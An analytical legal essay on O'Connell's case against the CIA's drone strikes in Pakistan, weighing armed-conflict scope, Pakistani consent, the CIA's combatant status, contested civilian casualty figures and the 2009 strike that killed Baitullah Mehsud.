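The subcommittee heard O'Connell, Anderson and two other law professors on 28 April 2010. In the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Rise of the Drones II* (2011), O'Connell said "the battlefield is a real place, where fighting occurs between organized armed groups". David Glazier of Loyola Law School, a former naval officer, replied that "battlefield" was a descriptive term, not a legal one. He thought enemy fighters remained targets almost anywhere, subject to the rights of neutral countries. O'Connell answered that her committee's 2008 report had established the definition of armed conflict "without doubt".

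The report does not settle their disagreement. O'Connell's committee defined when an armed conflict exists, and its members later wrote that the territorial scope of a conflict needed more research. The ruling in *Tadić* is more at odds with her position. The judges held that humanitarian law applies throughout the territory of the warring states, or in a civil war throughout the territory that a party controls, even where nobody is fighting. But they did not extend it to other countries, so the ruling does not support the idea of a worldwide war either.

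O'Connell's position also had an awkward result. Representative Bill Foster asked whether the Taliban, if they had drones, could lawfully attack the American operators in Nevada. Glazier said yes, but O'Connell said no, because there was no armed conflict in the United States and American forces were in Afghanistan at its government's invitation. Glazier objected that her position would let a country fire missiles from its own soil while remaining immune from attack.

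O'Connell was more persuasive when she asked why, if the war followed al-Qaeda everywhere, the United States could not kill its members at home, in Britain or in Germany. The chairman, John Tierney, had already asked whether a strike would be lawful in Texas. William Banks of Syracuse University replied that an arrest was possible there, and that the government should prefer arrest abroad too where possible. Anderson denied any general duty to arrest, though he thought the United States should probably consider going to the authorities in London first. Glazier would have ruled out a strike on a fighter who had moved to Yemen unless the fighter was about to attack the United States. All three of O'Connell's opponents therefore accepted some limit on the war, but they disagreed with her about whether location or necessity set it. In Waziristan, a test of necessity depends on what Pakistan's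 own forces could have done.

### Whether Pakistan agreed

Banks called the host state's consent important but not necessary, because self-defence could justify a strike without it. If the self-defence claim fails, as O'Connell argues, consent is decisive. She describes Pakistan's position as "mixed signals" at best. The president protested against some strikes, while the army and intelligence services reportedly helped with others, and the drones seemed to be flying from Pakistani airfields. O'Connell thinks the United States needed "express, public consent" of the kind it had from Afghanistan and Iraq. Without it, Pakistan could later claim compensation, and the Americans would struggle to prove a secret agreement in court.

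This is a warning about proof and does not establish that secret consent is invalid. *Congo v. Uganda*, her main authority here, gives little support for that conclusion. The International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any formality, but it also inferred earlier consent partly from Congo's failure to object. If a state can end its consent informally, it can presumably give it informally too. The UN's International Law Commission requires consent to be clearly established and actually expressed, but not published.

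Later disclosures supplied much of the missing proof of Pakistan's consent. In August 2008, according to a leaked cable from the American ambassador, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani said his government would "protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it". Another cable reported that the army chief, Ashfaq Kayani, asked in January 2008 for continuous Predator coverage of South Waziristan, though he may have meant surveillance alone. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler until 2008, told CNN in 2013 that he had approved strikes on a few occasions. That October *The Washington Post* described CIA documents and Pakistani memos indicating that officials in Islamabad had secretly endorsed the programme for years.

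Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, found strong evidence that senior Pakistani military and intelligence officers actively approved the strikes from June 2004 to June 2008, and that senior members of the government at least acquiesced. This evidence seriously weakens O'Connell's claim that Pakistan did not consent, though she could not have known most of it in July 2010. Anderson had suspected that Pakistan approved, and wrote that using the CIA gave its government a "fig leaf" because it could say that the American military was not fighting there.

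The disclosures do not amount to blanket permission. If Musharraf was telling the truth, he agreed only to strikes on isolated targets, and his consent would not cover other strikes. In May 2013 the Peshawar High Court ruled, on petitions brought for victims' families, that the strikes were illegal and violated Pakistan's sovereignty. It ordered the government to stop them, by shooting drones down if necessary. A Pakistani court cannot decide whether an earlier ruler's consent bound the state in international law. But in the same year Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, proposed that states should not be able to rely on consent that the host state's own law forbids. The court's ruling carries more weight if one accepts that proposal.

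### What Pakistan could agree to

O'Connell also argues that a government at peace cannot invite a foreign state to use force that the government may not use itself. This argument does not depend on the evidence that Pakistan privately approved the strikes. She criticises Sean Murphy, a law professor who had written at length about Pakistan's consent, for never asking what Pakistan had the power to consent to. Once a conflict exists, the government may ask for military help, but only with its own campaign. O'Connell told the subcommittee that the United States could not mount "some rogue operation of our own".

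Representative Jeff Flake pressed O'Connell about the man who had tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. He asked whether a strike would have been lawful if the Americans had known the man was training in a camp in Yemen and Yemen had given blanket approval, but the camp had nothing to do with Yemen's own wars. O'Connell said it would still have been unlawful, an answer that was consistent with her rule and shows how much the rule would forbid.

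Scholars of intervention by invitation support her in part. In 2011 the Institute of International Law, an association of senior jurists, declared that a request for military assistance must conform to the requesting state's own international obligations, which is close to O'Connell's principle. But the resolution covers assistance against unrest and terrorism below the level of civil war, so it allows foreign forces to help before a war has begun. The Institute had been stricter about help during a civil war, and in 1975 it told states not to assist either side.

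O'Connell also conflates two wrongs, though one can occur without the other. The ban on force in Article 2(4) protects Pakistan, which can waive that protection, but no government can waive a person's right to life on his behalf. A peacetime strike with Pakistan's consent might therefore be an unlawful killing without being an unlawful use of force against Pakistan. The victim's family would still have a grievance, but O'Connell would have to base this part of her case on human rights law rather than the law on resort to force.

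The strike that killed Nek Muhammad is the hardest for O'Connell to condemn on these grounds. He had fought the Pakistani army three months earlier, his truce with it had collapsed, and the journalist Mark Mazzetti later reported that Pakistani officials had wanted him dead and agreed to the strike. A defender can argue that the strike was part of Pakistan's own war and that Pakistan consented to it. Other strikes targeted commanders who had made peace with the army. Pakistan was not at war with them, and no one has shown that it specifically consented to each of those strikes.

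### Ramstein and the boat strikes

In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen. The complainants wanted Germany to stop the United States from relaying drone signals through the American air base at Ramstein. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state power and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found no such danger proven and dismissed the complaint, giving considerable weight to the German government's view that the American legal position was defensible. The judges did not declare the strikes lawful, but they evidently thought that positions other than O'Connell's were tenable.

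American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific are a simpler test of her threshold. They began in September 2025 and had killed more than a hundred people by the end of that year. The Trump administration said the boats were carrying drugs and told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. O'Connell called the strikes unlawful, because no hostilities were under way and, outside armed conflict, a state may kill deliberately only to save a life in immediate danger. The cartels may well be organised, but they were not fighting American forces at sea. Anderson's argument that a war extends to wherever its participants go does not help the administration, because it applies only if a war has already begun somewhere else.

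## Who carried out the strikes and whom they killed

As a fallback, O'Connell argues that the strikes would have broken humanitarian law even in a lawful war, mainly because the CIA had no right to fight and its missiles killed too many people besides their targets. Only the second reason depends on casualty figures, which nobody has been able to verify fully.

### The CIA's legal status

O'Connell argues that only members of a state's regular armed forces have a right to fight in an armed conflict. A soldier who kills within the rules has the combatant's privilege, so no court may try him for murder. CIA officers wear no uniform and are not subject to the military's chain of command or code of justice. She therefore classes them, like the militants they were hunting, as unlawful combatants who could be charged with a crime.

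Her opponents concede much of this. *A Qualified Defense of American Drone Attacks* (Barnidge 2012) argues that the laws of war still apply to a fighter who crosses a border, but it accepts that the CIA lacks the combatant's privilege. Paust says that CIA officers could face murder charges in Pakistan or the United States, though they might plead that they were defending others. He denies, however, that fighting without the privilege is itself a war crime. On this view, an officer without the privilege is exposed to ordinary criminal law, but the strike is not thereby unlawful under humanitarian law. O'Connell lists the CIA's role among the ways the campaign conflicted with the rules of war, and if Paust is right, it does not belong there.

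The US government could not easily give Paust's answer, because military prosecutors at Guantánamo were treating killings by unprivileged fighters as war crimes. David Glazier pointed this out in written testimony to Congress in April 2010, and said that by that standard CIA officers and the officials who authorised their attacks were committing war crimes too.

O'Connell's argument also has a technical problem. She takes the combatant's privilege from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that neither the United States nor Pakistan has ratified, yet she classifies the fighting in Pakistan as internal. International law gives nobody this privilege in an internal war. Government soldiers rely on their own country's law, and foreign troops usually rely on an agreement with the host country. Replacing the CIA with the Air Force would not have solved the problem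 without Pakistan's agreement. Paust avoids it by treating the war against the Taliban as international.

It is also unclear whether CIA staff fired the missiles. Fair (2014), in *Drones, spies, terrorists, and second-class citizenship in Pakistan*, writes that Air Force pilots flew the strikes in Pakistan under the authority of the CIA or a military special operations command. If so, O'Connell's objection applies mainly to the people at CIA headquarters who chose the targets and gave the orders.

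There is no combatant's privilege outside an armed conflict. This is a problem for Paust, who thinks self-defence can justify a strike even then. He proposes an implied immunity, because a state could hardly exercise the right if its agents risked a murder trial. His historical example only partly supports his view. In November 1840 New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, for murder and arson in the raid on the *Caroline*. Britain called the raid a public act, and Daniel Webster agreed that McLeod should not be prosecuted. New York tried him anyway, and he went free because he had an alibi.

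Paust acknowledges that states have not yet clearly affirmed such an immunity. Until they do, he recommends leaving the targeting to military personnel or enlisting the CIA's operators in the armed forces. He and O'Connell agree on this practical point.

### Counting the dead

O'Connell gives a ratio of fifty unintended deaths for every intended one. She takes it from Kilcullen and Exum, who reported 700 deaths in strikes that killed 14 leaders between 2006 and early 2009, and says that her research assistant confirmed the numbers on public websites. These numbers closely match an April 2009 tally in the Pakistani newspaper *The News*, which reported 687 civilians and 14 al-Qaeda leaders killed in 60 strikes and had no category for ordinary fighters. O'Connell does not mention Kilcullen and Exum's warning that the strikes probably killed more militants and fewer civilians than the Pakistani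 press reported.

O'Connell finds "similar ratios" in an October 2009 article by Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. They counted 750 to 1,000 deaths in 82 strikes since 2006, including about 20 leaders, or roughly 37 to 50 deaths per leader. O'Connell quotes them accurately in a note, but in the body of the paper writes that the strikes killed 750 to 1,000 "other persons", although the total includes the leaders. Correcting this hardly changes the ratio. More importantly, Bergen and Tiedemann put civilian deaths at only 250 to 320, about a third of the total, and counted the rest as militants, mostly of lower rank.

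In the same note, O'Connell dismisses the claim by the Long War Journal, a website that tracks the conflict, that only 10 per cent of the dead were civilians. She objects that the site relies on its own interpretation of who is a civilian. Later figures from the site, which Barnidge cites, work out to about 6 per cent. Paust cites the high civilian counts, the Long War Journal's count, and an estimate that about 400 of the 600 people killed since August 2008 were militants. He does not choose between them, because the facts are incomplete and people disagree about who counts as a civilian.

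New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, later built databases of individual strikes. The Bureau finds more civilian deaths, but both give totals close to Bergen and Tiedemann's.

| Count | Period | Total dead | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcullen and Exum | 2006 to early 2009 | about 700 | 14 leaders; the rest described as civilians |
| Bergen and Tiedemann | 2006 to October 2009 | 750–1,000 | 250–320 civilians |
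| Estimate cited by Paust | from August 2008 | about 600 | about 400 militants |
| Long War Journal, cited by Barnidge | from 2006, as cited in 2012 | about 2,330 | 138 civilians |
| New America, later database | 2004–2009 | about 1,030 | about 200 civilians and 160 unknown |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, later database | 2004–2009 | about 875–1,340 | about 270–540 civilians |

All the later counts are far below fifty civilians for each militant. The Bureau's figures, the least favourable to the CIA among them, suggest that 30 to 40 percent of those killed were civilians, which is still a heavy toll and far above the Long War Journal's figure.

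Fair considers all such casualty data "deeply flawed". Pakistani newspapers took their figures from the Taliban or from officials, and foreign newspapers repeated them. She prefers an Associated Press investigation that sent local reporters to the sites of ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous eighteen months. About eighty villagers told them that roughly 70 per cent of the dead were militants, or nearly 90 per cent excluding one attack in March 2011.

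But those strikes all came after the period O'Connell studied, so the villagers' accounts are little evidence about the early campaign, when civilian deaths seem to have been more common. Hossain (2013) cites a Bureau estimate of 474 to 881 civilian deaths for a longer period ending in 2012. If the Bureau's figures are comparable, more than half of those civilians died before 2010, although most of the strikes came later.

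### Unintended victims and civilians

O'Connell counts "unintended victims" instead of civilians because the United States knew little about anyone but its named targets, and because everyone is a civilian outside an armed conflict. The term fits her argument for the years before the fighting in Pakistan became an armed conflict.

O'Connell's fallback argument assumes that there was a war, and in a war a state may attack ordinary fighters as well as their commanders. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance, which O'Connell cites, allows attacks at any time on people with a "continuous combat function", its term for the role of a standing fighter in an armed group. A Taliban gunman killed beside his commander may therefore be a lawful target even if he was not the intended one. O'Connell overlooks this when she calls "fifty civilians killed for one suspected combatant" a textbook violation. Her source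 for the fifty compared the number of leaders killed with the number of all other people killed, so the fifty may include fighters who were lawful targets.

O'Connell assumes that the CIA worked from a list of names. Fair explains that from 2008 the CIA also carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified men whose behaviour resembled that of militants. The CIA intended to kill these men even though it did not know who they were, so it is a mistake to group them with unintended deaths when comparing the number of named leaders killed with the number of other people killed.

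Signature strikes give O'Connell a better argument under the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. An attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. O'Connell sets the standard too high when she objects that a drone's camera cannot show "with certainty" that a suspect is not a civilian. The guidance she quotes requires only as much certainty as one can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Even that is hard to achieve from the air in Waziristan, where many men who belong to no armed group carry rifles. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. This method reverses the presumption and helps explain why official estimates of civilian deaths were so low.

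### Proportionality and precautions

Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A lawyer has to apply this test to each attack separately, using what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand. Campaign totals combine very different cases. In the Bureau's count, two strikes in 2006 together killed at least ninety civilians. One hit the village of Damadola in an attempt to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, and the other hit a religious school at Chenagai. Even if both were unlawful, that would not make any other strike unlawful.

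A death toll also doesn't measure the military advantage gained. Jane Mayer told the radio programme Fresh Air that, according to the CIA, the drones had killed more than half of its twenty most-wanted al-Qaeda suspects. Neither figure shows whether a particular strike was proportionate. O'Connell says that proportionality is "not just a matter of numbers", but she bases her strongest accusation on a ratio.

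The totals are still relevant. Paust calls the fifty-to-one ratio "startling" and says that, if correct, it raises the possibility of reckless disregard for life. Commanders who knew of such a pattern and did nothing could be responsible for it. After enough strikes had killed families, the CIA could no longer claim that it had not expected such deaths. The totals also fit more naturally into O'Connell's argument about self-defence, where proportionality concerns the use of force as a whole.

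An attacker must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. O'Connell's examples are giving advance warning, never attacking homes, or attacking only at night in open spaces. The law does not require these in every case. The treaty excuses an attacker from giving a warning when circumstances do not permit it, and a house can become a lawful target if fighters use it. But in June 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, sharply restricted air strikes on houses thought to be sheltering insurgents, which is good evidence that more restraint was feasible in Pakistan too.

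Paust says that militants who deliberately mix with civilians to shield themselves can be responsible for the resulting deaths, but that their violation does not release the attacker from its own duties. A commander who sleeps in his relatives' house is not necessarily using them as shields. Barnidge adds that humanitarian law does not require the United States to publish its targeting rules. He is probably right, though this leaves the CIA's precautions impossible to check.

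### The killing of Baitullah Mehsud

O'Connell most closely examines the strike of 5 August 2009. That night, Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, was on the roof of his father-in-law's house in South Waziristan with his wife beside him. The Daily Star's *Mehsud was on drip when caught by drone attack* reports that two Taliban fighters told *The New York Times* that his father-in-law's brother, a medical practitioner, was treating him for a kidney ailment. Mehsud also had diabetes.

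O'Connell writes that the strike on Mehsud "killed twelve for one intended target". Her total includes Mehsud, so eleven other people died. Mayer's report in *The New Yorker* gives the same total: Mehsud, his wife, her parents, a lieutenant and seven bodyguards. Paust counts thirteen dead, nine Taliban members and four other people, because he includes the uncle who was treating Mehsud. Mayer places the uncle on the roof but does not list him among the dead. Mayer's figures, nine fighters and three others, support Paust's argument slightly better than his own count does.

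The CIA gave a much lower figure. Airwars, a monitoring group that hosts the Bureau's records, quotes the journalist Joby Warrick's account that the agency reported two deaths in its first summary and said the building was still standing. American officials continued to insist on that number. The press accounts are more detailed, but their numbers also come from sources readers cannot check.

O'Connell asks whether Mehsud was too ill to be a lawful target, since the rule she cites protects anyone whom sickness has left "defenceless". She admits that nobody could tell without knowing more about his condition, and that he may still have been giving orders by telephone. Barnidge replies that a sick fighter loses this protection if he commits a hostile act. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that Mehsud was discussing military matters with his men, but that is a guess. A simpler answer is that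 being on a drip does not show that Mehsud was incapacitated, and the reports describe a chronic illness that had not stopped him from leading the group.

Barnidge is less persuasive when he says that a reasonable person "could have had no doubt" about Mehsud's status. He also suggests that the CIA could have lawfully aimed at the bodyguards and treated Mehsud's death as incidental. This would let an attacker evade the protection owed to a sick commander simply by naming his guards as the target.

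The bodyguards are an easier case, and were probably lawful targets if Mayer's description of them is accurate. O'Connell says they were not taking a direct part in hostilities when the missiles struck, but concedes they probably had a continuous combat function. Paust adds that under the Red Cross guidance, even a civilian who defends a military target from enemy attack is taking a direct part in hostilities.

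The comparison therefore counts only the wife, her parents and the uncle as civilians. Airwars quotes a *New York Times* report that Obama approved the strike through his adviser John Brennan, and adds that Obama knew civilians might be present. Officials had therefore at least considered the risk, which counts against O'Connell's statement that the United States apparently took none of the necessary precautions. It also means they accepted that Mehsud's wife would probably die.

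Paust and Barnidge both judge the strike proportionate because Mehsud was so important. Barnidge calls this as much an ethical judgement as a legal one. The military advantage also depends on whose war is being considered. Mehsud led the alliance fighting the Pakistani state, so his death was a large gain in Pakistan's war, but his importance to the American war is less clear. Barnidge mentions his alleged support for the insurgency in Afghanistan, while Fair lists him among Pakistan's enemies who posed no significant imminent threat to the United States. The strike was probably proportionate if considered as part of Pakistan's war, and O'Connell would have done better to choose another example.

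The CIA's earlier attempts to kill Mehsud give O'Connell stronger evidence. In June 2009 it killed one of his commanders and struck the man's funeral later the same day, reportedly because it expected Mehsud to attend. Airwars records at least sixty reported deaths, including between eighteen and fifty civilians. Mehsud was unharmed and may never have been there. Striking a funeral crowd makes civilian deaths almost certain, and the military advantage depended on a guess that Mehsud would attend. O'Connell mentions this strike only in a note.

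Other attempts on Mehsud killed mostly militants. The blog emptywheel quotes Mayer's account of a strike on 14 February 2009 that killed more than thirty people, twenty-five of them apparently members of al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Mayer estimated that between 207 and 321 people besides Mehsud died in the hunt for him. Many of them may have been lawful targets, so this total does not show that the hunt was disproportionate.

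### Why so many people died

O'Connell offers several explanations for the number of unintended deaths. The best supported is poor information. The United States had few reliable sources in Pakistan, and Mayer described the local informants as notoriously unreliable. On 23 January 2009, Obama's third full day in office, a missile hit the wrong house near Wana. It killed a pro-government tribal leader's family, including three children.

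The view from the air was also limited. O'Connell quotes a 2002 article about Afghanistan that compared using a Predator's camera to "looking through a soda straw". This made it hard to tell a Saudi headdress from an Afghan one, though she acknowledges that the technology was improving.

O'Connell draws on Dave Grossman, a retired officer who wrote about the psychology of killing, to argue that people kill more readily when they are physically and culturally distant from their victims. She imagines a young Christian drone pilot in suburban Las Vegas watching villagers in Muslim Pakistan on a screen that resembles a video game.

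Fair rejects this image as a "gross mischaracterization". She cites pilots who told the journalist David Sanger that they watched targets for days, saw them play with their children and felt more like snipers than pilots. A single Reaper patrol required 171 people, including intelligence staff. The pilots' accounts weaken the claim that distance made the operators indifferent, but they do not show that operators who watched a man for days knew who else was inside his house. Pilots also have an interest in describing their work as careful.

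O'Connell's claim that CIA staff had no training in the laws of war would apply to the military too. The former drone commander she interviewed said he had received none in seventeen years of active duty, and an Army lawyer had received three days of international law on his specialised course. If poor training caused the deaths, handing the strikes to the Air Force would not have prevented them. Paust also notes law professor Geoffrey Corn's remark that the Army had trained the CIA's own lawyers in the subject.

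Her last explanation, which cites the defence analyst Peter Singer, is that pilots tend to trust a computer over their own judgement if it registers that a suspect's gun has recently been fired. She expects this habit to grow as each pilot oversees several drones and makes more split-second decisions. She concedes that the computer was not technically deciding to strike, but writes that decision-making by computer was "becoming the reality".

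O'Connell gives no example of this from Pakistan, and the CIA often had plenty of time. It watched one al-Qaeda suspect for more than a week before killing him in 2005, according to Airwars' *The Bush Years*. Before the strike on Mehsud, the agency correctly identified him and referred the decision to the president. Mehsud's wife died because officials decided to fire while she was beside him.
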